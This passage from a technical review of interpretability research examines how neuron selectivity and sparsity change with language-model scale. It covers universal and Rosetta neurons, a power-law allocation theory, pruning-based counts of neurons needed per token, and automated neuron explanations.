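This makes it easier to count the neurons for a concept. Suppose a model has twelve neurons that write "French", two in each of six layers. A probe restricted to one layer finds at most two of them, but a search for similar output vectors could find all twelve. If a larger model also had twelve such neurons, but one in each of twelve layers, the probe would find one instead of two, and the concept would seem more localized even though the total number of neurons was the same.

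A neuron's layer limits what it can affect, because its output reaches only later layers. A neuron in layer 2 can influence nearly all of a model's processing, while one in the last layer can change only the prediction. Switching off a neuron can therefore have very different effects depending on its layer, even if the output vector is the same.

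## Do some neurons become more selective while the rest stay mixed?

In the Pythia models, randomly chosen neurons looked less selective as the models grew, but the ten best language neurons kept high scores at every size. This could happen if a small group of neurons becomes more selective with scale while a much larger group does not. Testing this requires a way to sort neurons without a list of concepts, because any list leaves out most of what a large model has learned. One way is to check whether each neuron has a similar counterpart in other, independently trained models. The resulting counts and shares describe a whole population of neurons, not the neurons for any one concept.

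### Universal neurons in GPT-2

If neurons in two models trained from different random weights are active on the same text, the likely cause is something in the language rather than an accident of one training run. Wes Gurnee, who led the sparse-probing study of Pythia, looked for such neurons with a different group in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random weights and calculated the Pearson correlation between neurons in different models. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

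With so many candidates, every neuron will correlate with one of them by chance, so the researchers also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a real neuron, averaged over the other copies, exceeded its best correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5.

Only 1.23 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal. These neurons were inactive on most text and occasionally very active, as we would expect of monosemantic neurons, while the scores of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. Many universal neurons were also easy to describe. Some responded to one word, some to medical text, and one to a comma in the previous token. Of the 26 letters, 18 had a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens that begin with it.

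In GPT-2 Small, 4.16 percent of neurons were universal. Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons, but only 1.26 percent of them were universal, so something other than size must account for the threefold difference. This makes it doubtful that the share falls as models grow, a possibility the researchers raised.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80 percent were still universal at later stages. Ablating them raised prediction error significantly, so the models use them. But this is the effect of a group of neurons in small models, so it doesn't show how a single neuron's effect changes with model size.

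### How Dravid and colleagues match neurons

The name "Rosetta neurons" comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), which matched neurons across image classifiers, image generators and other vision models. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues used the idea to compare models of very different sizes, including language models.

They first run the same 10 million tokens from the Pile through two models of similar size, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut the text only where both have a boundary and average each neuron's activation within each piece. For neuron $u$ in one model and $v$ in the other, with average activations $\bar{a}$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ over $T$ pieces of text, the similarity is the Pearson correlation:

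$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{a_u(t) - \bar{a}_u}{\sigma_u} \cdot \frac{a_v(t) - \bar{a}_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Two neurons match if each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning that neither has a higher correlation with any other neuron in the opposite model. Suppose a Pythia neuron's highest correlation with any OPT neuron is 0.80, but that OPT neuron has a correlation of 0.85 with a different Pythia neuron. The first Pythia neuron then has no match. There is no minimum correlation, so even a weakly correlated pair can match.

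The language models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For the vision models, which have 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the researchers used 50,000 generated pictures to match image generators with models that analyse images.

### More matched neurons, but a smaller share

The number of Rosetta neurons grew with model size in both language and vision, following a power law:

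$$\text{number of Rosetta neurons} = c N^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. An exponent of 1 would keep the share constant, so any value between 0 and 1 means the number rises while the share falls. The table shows what this implies for a fiftyfold increase in neurons, from 40,000 to 2,000,000.

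| Exponent | Rosetta neurons | Their share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 7.1-fold | falls to 14% of its earlier value |
| 0.6 | up 10.5-fold | falls to 21% |
| 0.7 | up 15.5-fold | falls to 31% |

A larger model has more neurons to search, which alone could produce more matches. To check, Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to networks with random, untrained weights and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also compared trained models after shuffling the text positions of one model, which keeps each neuron's range of activations but removes any similarity in what the neurons respond to. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend. When they loosened the rule to accept any pair of neurons ranked among each other's top few, the number of matches rose but the exponents stayed well below 1.

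These checks make it unlikely that the growth in number is an artefact of the search. The evidence that the share falls is weaker. Every language comparison above 1.5 billion parameters includes an OPT model, and Voita and colleagues found that OPT models have more dead neurons as they grow. A neuron that never activates cannot correlate with anything, so dead neurons may explain some of the fall, though probably not all of it. If half of a large OPT model's neurons were dead, its Rosetta share among live neurons would be twice its share among all neurons, and a fivefold fall would still be a 2.5-fold fall. The share also fell in the comparison between Pythia and GPT-2, though that covers only three sizes.

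The law doesn't hold for every model either. The number of Rosetta neurons rose steadily with size in the vision model DINOv2, but not in the later DINOv3. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons.

### Why the number might grow more slowly than the model

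Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as the result of many features competing for a limited supply of clean neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much a clean representation of each would reduce prediction error, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ falls as a power of its rank:

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

A feature's isolation score $s_r$ measures how cleanly the feature is represented by its best neuron. It is the variance in that neuron's activation that comes from the feature, divided by the variance from everything else. For example, a French feature that accounts for nine tenths of its best neuron's variance scores 9. A score above 1 means the feature accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance, so two features can't both score above 1 on the same neuron.

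Isolation has diminishing returns. If we use the neuron to estimate how active the feature is, the uncertainty that remains is proportional to $1/(1+s_r)$. Raising the score from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, but raising it from 9 to 10 removes only about a tenth of what is left. The benefit is therefore logarithmic. The total amount of isolation is also limited, because normalisation bounds the average variance per neuron and no neuron is free of noise, so the budget grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The problem is then to choose the scores that

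$$\text{maximise } \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. A small increase in $s_r$ adds a benefit of $w_r/(1+s_r)$ per unit. At the best allocation, this must be equal for every feature that gets any isolation, since otherwise moving some of the budget from one feature to another would help. If $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation runs out, the common value is $w_{r_0}$, which gives

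$$1 + s_r = \frac{w_r}{w_{r_0}} = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} \quad \text{for } r \le r_0$$

and a score of zero for every feature after that. Adding up the scores shows how far the budget stretches. For large $r_0$, the total is close to $r_0^{\beta}/(\beta - 1)$. Setting this equal to $\kappa N$ gives

$$r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

A feature has a Rosetta neuron if its score is above some threshold $\tau$, and features up to rank $r_0 (1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$ meet this condition. The number of Rosetta neurons is therefore also proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$. This number grows more slowly than the model because part of each increase in the budget goes to features that already have clean neurons.

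An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.67. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons gives some isolation to its 1,000 most important features. With 2,000,000 neurons, the limit moves from rank 1,000 to about rank 10,500, and the scores change as follows.

| Rank of feature | Isolation score, 40,000 neurons | Isolation score, 2,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 2,320 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 49 |
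| 5,000 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Dravid and colleagues predict from this that neurons will polarise. The average isolation score of Rosetta neurons should grow as $N^{1-1/\beta}$, nearly fivefold in this example. The other neurons have to represent everything else, so the clean isolation available to each should fall to about a fifth, leaving a growing number of polysemantic neurons.

The second half of the prediction depends on the assumption that superposition persists, with features always outnumbering neurons and growing in number at least as fast as neurons do. The mixed background that the theory predicts is therefore partly built into its assumptions.

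Dravid and colleagues also don't measure $\beta$ independently of the exponents it is meant to explain. One outside estimate comes from Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, whose results for Pythia correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.08 if importance follows frequency exactly. The number of Rosetta neurons would then grow as $N^{0.92}$, or 37-fold in the example instead of about tenfold. The two estimates don't support each other, but this doesn't refute the theory, because importance also depends on how much a feature improves each prediction. Dravid and colleagues did simulate networks that follow the theory and recovered the expected exponents by matching neurons. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real networks allocate their neurons this way.

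The theory describes only the cleanest neuron for each feature, not how many other neurons carry that feature. It therefore can't explain why removing one French neuron had about a fortieth of the effect in the largest Pythia model that it had in the smallest.

### Measuring selectivity from a neuron's output

In language models, the researchers tested the prediction by looking at which tokens each neuron promotes. They compared the neuron's output vector with the vector for every token in the final matrix, the one that turns the residual stream into predictions. This gives a cosine similarity $c_t$ for each token $t$. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, a measure of how far a few values stand out from the rest:

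$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (c_t - \bar{c})^4}{\left(\text{average of } (c_t - \bar{c})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

A bell curve scores 0, so a neuron with no particular connection to any token should score about 0. A neuron that strongly promotes a few tokens scores much higher. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average score for Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons stayed near 0.

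High kurtosis means that a neuron's output is concentrated on a few tokens, but those tokens may be unrelated. A neuron that promotes five words about cricket and five about tax could score as highly as one that promotes ten words about cricket. Low kurtosis doesn't mean that a neuron is mixed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that promote tokens beginning with a space and suppress all others. Their function is simple, but their kurtosis is low because they affect the whole vocabulary. A neuron that passes information to later layers may also have little direct effect on any token.

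Kurtosis can also rise because larger models have wider residual streams. Suppose a neuron's output vector has a similarity of 0.5 with ten tokens out of 50,000 and is unrelated to the rest. In a stream of 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, chance similarities with the other tokens are typically about 0.036, and the excess kurtosis is about 7. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, chance similarities shrink to about 0.016 and the excess kurtosis rises to about 140, although the neuron promotes the same ten tokens just as strongly. Its effect on the prediction is more precise because it disturbs other tokens less, but this comes from the wider stream, not from the neuron representing fewer features. Neurons that promote no particular tokens would have excess kurtosis near zero at any width, so width alone could produce some of the divergence that Dravid and colleagues found.

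### Asking another model to judge

Vision models have no vocabulary to compare neurons with, so the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active, and asked it whether a single visual feature explained all 20. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the proportion of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

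To check how reliable these judgements were, the researchers had GPT-5.4 use the images it had seen to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough to compare large groups, but the test covered only the smallest OpenCLIP model, so we don't know whether GPT-5.4 is equally reliable for larger ones. The 20 strongest images also reveal little about a neuron's weaker activations. When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 more images per neuron, it judged fewer neurons monosemantic in both groups, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

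### From general prose to code and mathematics

If larger models isolate features further down the ranking, their Rosetta neurons should include more specialised ones. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron, then divided each document type's share of those passages by its share of the Pile. Code makes up 12 percent of the Pile's tokens, so it would score 2 if it supplied 24 percent of the top passages.

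As the Pythia models grew, the scores for code and mathematics rose and those for general prose and conversation fell. Every Pythia model trained on the same data, so extra code in the larger models' training data can't explain the shift. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift, while randomly chosen neurons outside the Rosetta group showed no consistent change in either family. The mathematics result covers only DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated school problems. Research papers full of equations count as scientific text.

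One Rosetta neuron shows how selective these neurons can be. The researchers picked the most strongly activated Rosetta neuron among those in Pythia-6.9B whose top-activating passages in the Pile were JavaScript. They ranked a collection of functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation, then kept as many of the top functions as there were JavaScript functions in the collection. This selection had an F1 of 0.98. A JavaScript neuron from the same layer but outside the Rosetta group reached only 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06, because it also responded to PHP and other web code.

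They also trained a GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower is better. Training on random code gave a perplexity of 3.59, the ordinary neuron's selection gave 3.23, the Rosetta neuron's selection gave 3.02, and all the correctly labelled JavaScript gave 3.01. This is strong evidence that one neuron can be highly selective in a model with half a million neurons. The researchers didn't repeat the test in smaller models, so it doesn't show a trend with scale.

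### Does matching favour selective neurons?

Under the allocation theory, matching picks out selective neurons by design. If a feature has the same isolation score $s$ in two models, and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the correlation between them is

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 9 gives 0.9. Neurons with one dominant feature therefore match more easily, so we should expect Rosetta neurons to be more selective than the rest at any model size. This difference can be evidence of polarisation only if it changes with model size.

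Even that change could come from how matching selects neurons. Suppose selectivity is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among the neurons of both a small and a large model, and matching always picks the most selective ones. If it picks the top 10 percent in the small model and the top 2 percent in the large one, the average selectivity of matched neurons rises from 95 to 99, although neurons in the large model are no more selective overall.

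But in this example the average for unmatched neurons also rises, from 45 to 49, because some fairly selective neurons no longer have a match. Dravid and colleagues found that the average for unmatched neurons fell. This decline is therefore better evidence of polarisation than the rise among matched neurons, and it is clearest in the vision models. In the language models, the kurtosis of unmatched neurons was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall. A more direct test would compare the most selective 1 percent of neurons in models of each size, without matching them first.

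### Are the unmatched neurons really mixed?

A neuron can fail to match even if it is perfectly selective. If one model has twelve nearly identical neurons for the start of a text and another has ten, at least two will have no partner. Such groups are common. The GPT-2 study found 105 universal neurons for the start of a text in a single model. Few of these apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they may differ on rarer features, or each may make its own small errors that average out across the group. If larger models have more such groups, the Rosetta share will fall even if polysemanticity does not increase.

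Models can also divide a concept in different ways. One might have separate neurons for French news and French fiction, while another separates European from Canadian French. Each neuron is selective, but if the two divisions are unrelated and each splits French in half, no neuron in one model will correlate much above 0.5 with any neuron in the other. In gated models such as Qwen2.5, two neurons whose activations match only when positive will also have a lower correlation.

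In Cammarata's account of scaling, most unmatched neurons could be selective. He trained an improved version of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found it readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broad concepts, such as cars, while those in the larger versions covered particular kinds of car. He also estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function if we count positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in the model they studied contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Both results are hard to reconcile with a large background of polysemantic neurons, but neither study sorts neurons by whether they recur in other models, and the studies use different tests of what counts as one concept.

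Some of what models have in common may not be in individual neurons. Dravid and colleagues point out that their method misses attention heads, circuits and combinations of neurons that several models share. If two models represent a feature by the same pattern across many neurons, but arrange the pattern differently, matching single neurons won't reveal it. So larger models don't necessarily have less in common just because fewer of their neurons match. How much this matters for interpretability is uncertain, because Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are designed to capture combinations of neurons.

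### Why random neurons look less selective

The split that Dravid and colleagues describe would explain the random-sample results in Pythia. If a sample of 1,000 neurons from Pythia-70M contained 100 Rosetta neurons, and their number grew as the total neuron count to the power 0.6, a sample of 1,000 from Pythia-6.9B would contain about 22. This drop could lower the sample's average selectivity even if every Rosetta neuron had become more selective.

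It would also explain why the best language neurons kept their high scores. Languages are common enough to rank high in importance, so their neurons should be among the first that a model isolates. The sampled neurons also looked less selective for programming languages, which could be consistent with the shift towards code. If code neurons doubled as a proportion of Rosetta neurons while the Rosetta share fell to 22 percent of its earlier value, they would become less than half as common among all neurons.

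No one appears to have applied the random-sample test separately to Rosetta neurons and the rest, so this explanation remains untested.

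## How many neurons does a model need for each token as it grows?

A neuron that responds to JavaScript should have little effect on a model's predictions for a sentence about cricket. If larger models have more such specialised neurons, they should need a smaller share of their neurons for any one token. Researchers test this by switching off the least active neurons and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. This gives the number and share of neurons needed for everything the model does on a token, not for a single concept.

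### Switching off the weakest activations

The test ranks the neurons in each layer by the absolute value of their activations on the current token. It keeps the strongest, sets the rest to zero, and has the model predict the next token. It repeats the ranking for every token, so a neuron zeroed on one token may be kept on the next.

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons. Keeping the strongest 320 and zeroing the rest (92.2 percent) raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

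If the loss started at 2, it rose by 0.058, which raises perplexity by about 6 percent. That average increase could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from one token in fifty becoming much harder to predict, with the probability of the right answer falling about eighteenfold, while the rest were unaffected. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning after pruning, which suggests that some of the damage was concentrated in a small share of tokens.

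They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its values. If each neuron matters on about 6 percent of tokens, then on average about 6 percent of neurons matter on each token, because both percentages count the same pairs of neurons and tokens. This is close to the 7.8 percent of neurons that the pruning test kept.

When a model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each token, its average neuron is needed less often. That neuron can still serve several unrelated purposes, so it isn't necessarily more selective.

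### One loss budget for 23 models

One model can't show a trend with size, so inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to hold the rise to 2.9 percent. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense.

In Gemma 3, the fall in share from 37.9 to 21.5 percent was too small to offset a 36-fold rise in the total number of neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold:

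$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

As models grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell in all four dense families, but the number rose. The families cover different size ranges, so the last column of the table gives the average rise in that number per doubling of parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
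| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

Gemma's neuron count rises the most, partly because its models span the widest range of sizes, but the families still differ after adjusting for this. inneratom-ai also compared two mixture-of-experts Granite models and again found that the larger one needs more neurons per token, mostly because it has more layers.

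A percentage limit on the rise in loss is a little stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. A rise of 2.9 percent is 0.10 for a model with a loss of 3.5 but only 0.07 for one with a loss of 2.3. This raises the neuron counts for large models, though it is unlikely to explain much of a twentyfold increase.

Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the number of neurons needed per token grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.84. The number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 in Dravid and colleagues' comparisons. If both trends hold in the same models, Rosetta neurons probably make up a smaller share of the neurons a model needs for a typical token as it grows.

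### The expert that was left out

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, which processes every token whichever other experts the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this expert intact and didn't count its neurons. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of active neurons that the test had kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. That is what we would expect if the shared expert has 512 neurons in each layer:

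$$\frac{320 + 512}{4{,}096 + 512} \approx 0.18$$

The 18 percent figure overestimates how many neurons the model needs, because it includes every neuron in the shared expert whether or not it matters. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model stayed within the budget with 12 percent of them, or about 550 per layer.

This makes the model less sparse than the original result implied, but 12 percent is still well below the 21.5 percent that Gemma 3 27B needs. The gap between the two designs is much wider if we divide by all the neurons in the model. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a similar model, sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so 12 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts would be less than 1 percent of all its expert neurons.

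### How much of the selectivity comes from the router?

The other objection from inneratom-ai is that neurons inside experts may look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it. If the router sends one expert mostly numbers and punctuation, even neurons that do little to tell tokens apart will have their strongest activations on numbers and punctuation.

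To test this, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with groups made by k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups as on the router's, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models comes from looking at a narrow set of tokens.

This objection may not matter much to someone monitoring a mixture-of-experts model, because the router is part of the model and a neuron that runs on only a few kinds of token is easier to interpret, whatever the reason. It matters more when comparing designs. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that single neurons detect concepts better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, and the router could account for some of that advantage.

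It is unclear whether the objection applies to Goodfire's results. inneratom-ai has not run the k-means test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing. Goodfire doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the post's invitation to respond.

### Accuracy as the target

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found much the same trend using a different target. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, they measured how many activations a model can lose while keeping at least 99 percent of its accuracy on nine benchmarks, including science questions and trivia.

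They kept just enough of a layer's largest activations to reach a chosen fraction of the layer's total, again ignoring signs. Suppose six neurons have activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 10, so a fraction of 0.8 keeps the first two neurons and zeroes the other four. This rule keeps more neurons when activity is spread more evenly.

The table shows the share that each model had to keep. The number is that share multiplied by the model's total neurons.

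| Model | Total neurons | Share needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 179,712 | 49.8% | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,333,248 | 25.9% | 345,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 55.6% | 73,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 48.1% | 221,000 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 116,736 | 53.5% | 62,000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 663,552 | 28.3% | 188,000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,769,472 | 34.3% | 608,000 |

In each family, the largest model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest model does, but a larger number of them. In Qwen2.5, however, the share rises between the 14B and 32B models, and the number more than triples. Szatkowski and colleagues think this may be partly because Qwen's dimensions grow unevenly. The 32B model has twice as many neurons per layer as the 14B model but the same residual stream width.

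Further training can change the share of neurons a model needs for each token as much as size does. Training Gemma 3 27B to follow instructions cut its share from 25.9 to 16.0 percent, while the 1B model stayed at about 50 percent. From 1B to 27B, the number of neurons needed rises 3.9-fold in the original models but 2.4-fold in the instruction-trained ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, the same kind of training raised the share from 28.8 to 40.2 percent.

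Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundancy. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's activations, and found that it fell relative to the number of neurons as models grew. However, they calculated it on batches of text, and a batch can't contain more independent patterns than it has tokens. With 2,000 tokens in a batch, the highest possible effective rank would be 29 percent of the number of neurons in a Gemma 3 1B layer and 9 percent in a 27B layer. This ratio could therefore fall as layers widen even if redundancy stayed the same.

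### Models trained from scratch

Released models of different sizes often differ in shape and training too, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem in *Sparsing Law* by training their own models, which had similar proportions and 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the share of neurons a model needs for each token hardly changed with size.

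They ranked neurons by the length of the vector each one adds to the residual stream, then dropped the lowest-ranked neurons until the error in each layer reached a set level:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{length of the dropped neurons' combined output}}{\text{length of the whole layer's output}}$$

They set this level to the same value in every layer, so that perplexity rose by 1 percent. This is a stricter limit than a 2.9 percent rise in loss.

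The share of neurons needed for each token, projected to unlimited training data, fell by 2.7 percentage points between the smallest and largest models with Swish gates, but rose by 1.7 points with ReLU gates. A later ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters needed 6.48 percent of its neurons, close to the share in the smaller ReLU models. If the share is constant, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to the model's total.

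Luo and colleagues also compared activity on 71,549 tokens and found that most activated a similar share of neurons at every model size. They propose that neurons specialise in the same way in small and large models, with each function using a fixed share of them. This would fit the French neurons in Pythia, where the effect of removing one neuron fell by about the same factor as the number of neurons rose. But Luo and colleagues infer this from overall activity and did not identify the neurons for any particular function.

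Their results on training may explain part of the disagreement with the other studies. In models with Swish gates, the share of neurons needed rises during training towards a limit, and larger models approach the limit more slowly. A large model could therefore look sparser than a small one partly because it is still further from its limit. The range of sizes may also matter, since a gradual trend is harder to see across a twelvefold range than across Gemma's hundredfold range.

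Differences in shape probably don't explain why the share of neurons needed falls in Gemma. Luo and colleagues found that wider, shallower models needed a larger share of their neurons, up to a point. In Gemma 3, the ratio of stream width to number of layers rises from 44 at 1B to 87 at 27B, which should have raised the share. But they tested the effect of shape only in 0.1B models with ReLU gates, so the finding may not apply to Gemma.

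The method used to count active neurons can affect the result more than anything discussed above. In one 0.8B ReLU model, a ranking-based method classed 61 percent fewer neurons as active than the usual method of counting every activation above zero. Counts from studies that use different methods therefore aren't comparable, even for similar models.

*Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) trained tiny transformers on sequences of five tokens from a vocabulary of five. This allows only 3,125 different inputs, so the study recorded every neuron on all of them and didn't have to choose which text to test.

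Larger models activated a lower proportion of their neurons on average. At a width of 64, more than a quarter of the neurons were active at least once but on at most 5 percent of tokens. The possible inputs stayed the same as the models grew, so this supports the argument that extra capacity lets neurons specialise when there is nothing new to learn.

### From a whole token to one concept

The number of neurons a model needs per token can rise even if each concept takes about as many neurons as before. Suppose the smallest Gemma model represents 500 features on a token with 28 neurons each, or 14,000 in total. If the largest represents 10,000 features on the same token, its 286,000 neurons come to about 29 per feature. The number per token would be twenty times higher because the larger model represents more features, and each feature would be about as localized as in the smaller model.

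The two kinds of count differ by a factor of about 1,000 even within one model. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 221,000 neurons to keep its accuracy on the nine benchmarks, but Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

The 200 neurons are enough because the test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Neurons that respond to English, or signal that a verb comes next, behave much the same in both sentences. Ablating these neurons to their average activations preserves the information common to both sentences, so the 200 neurons carry only the difference between singular and plural.

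Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. They chose units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, some with a clause or phrase between subject and verb, and tested them on 40 new pairs. With integrated gradients, the neuron groups had to be somewhat larger than the feature groups to do equally well, but this difference disappeared with RelP, the method they preferred.

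Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model. An autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so the comparison had to treat the leftover error as a separate unit, which nobody can interpret.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. For this question, the search returned 257 neurons. Using existing descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the researchers picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital.

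Strengthening or reversing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. So one neuron can still have a large effect on a specific step, even in a model with nearly half a million neurons.

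A small set of neurons can still be hard to understand because the connections between them also matter. For subject–verb agreement, recovering over 80 percent of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set of neurons is too large for a person to interpret easily.

They report supporting results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but they compared neurons with autoencoder features, not small models with large ones. No one appears to have traced the same behaviour in several sizes of one model family and counted the neurons involved. Doing so would show whether the number of neurons per concept rises with the number per token.

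## Can most neurons in large models be described after all?

Arora and colleagues could sort the neurons behind the Dallas question into groups because each neuron already had a written description. Such descriptions help only if they match what the neurons do. In the first large attempts to check this, in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that most neurons were hard to describe, and OpenAI's results were worse for larger models. By November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Goodfire were arguing that people can describe most neurons after all. They disagree with the older work about selectivity, not about how many neurons encode a concept.

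### Scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, based on the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated it most. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a test passage. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. At a score of 0.8, the predictions account for 64 percent of the variance.

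Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. Cammarata, who had the original idea for the project, says about 1.7 percent of neurons are interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Later that year, a human rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

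Correlation was a cheap substitute for a better test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the guessed ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give the formula, which in words is

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in predictions with guessed activations}}{\text{change in predictions with the activation fixed at its average}}$$

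If fixing the activation changes the predictions by 0.020 and using the guesses changes them by 0.005, the score is 0.75. An explanation that helps no more than knowing the average scores 0.

Even the best explanations were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activated on all the text that fit their explanation and on no other text. The top 0.6 percent of GPT-4's explanations had a precision of only 0.64, so about a third of the positive predictions were wrong.

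### Why scores fell in larger models

Bills and colleagues also varied the size of the model they were explaining. Atkinson and Feucht report that the explanation scores "plummet" as that model gets larger. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain, and scores did fall with depth within GPT-2 XL.

This was the most direct evidence in 2023 that neurons become harder to describe with scale, but a low score doesn't mean that a neuron is polysemantic. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The explanations also covered only what activates a neuron, not what effect it has. A neuron that is active on full stops could help count sentences or help capitalize the next word, and "responds to full stops" would describe both equally well.

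The scores also depend on who writes the explanation. They rose when a more capable model wrote it, and when GPT-4 revised its first explanation after looking for counterexamples. Human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. If neurons in larger models respond to more specialised things, the same explainer could score lower on them even if each neuron is as selective as before.

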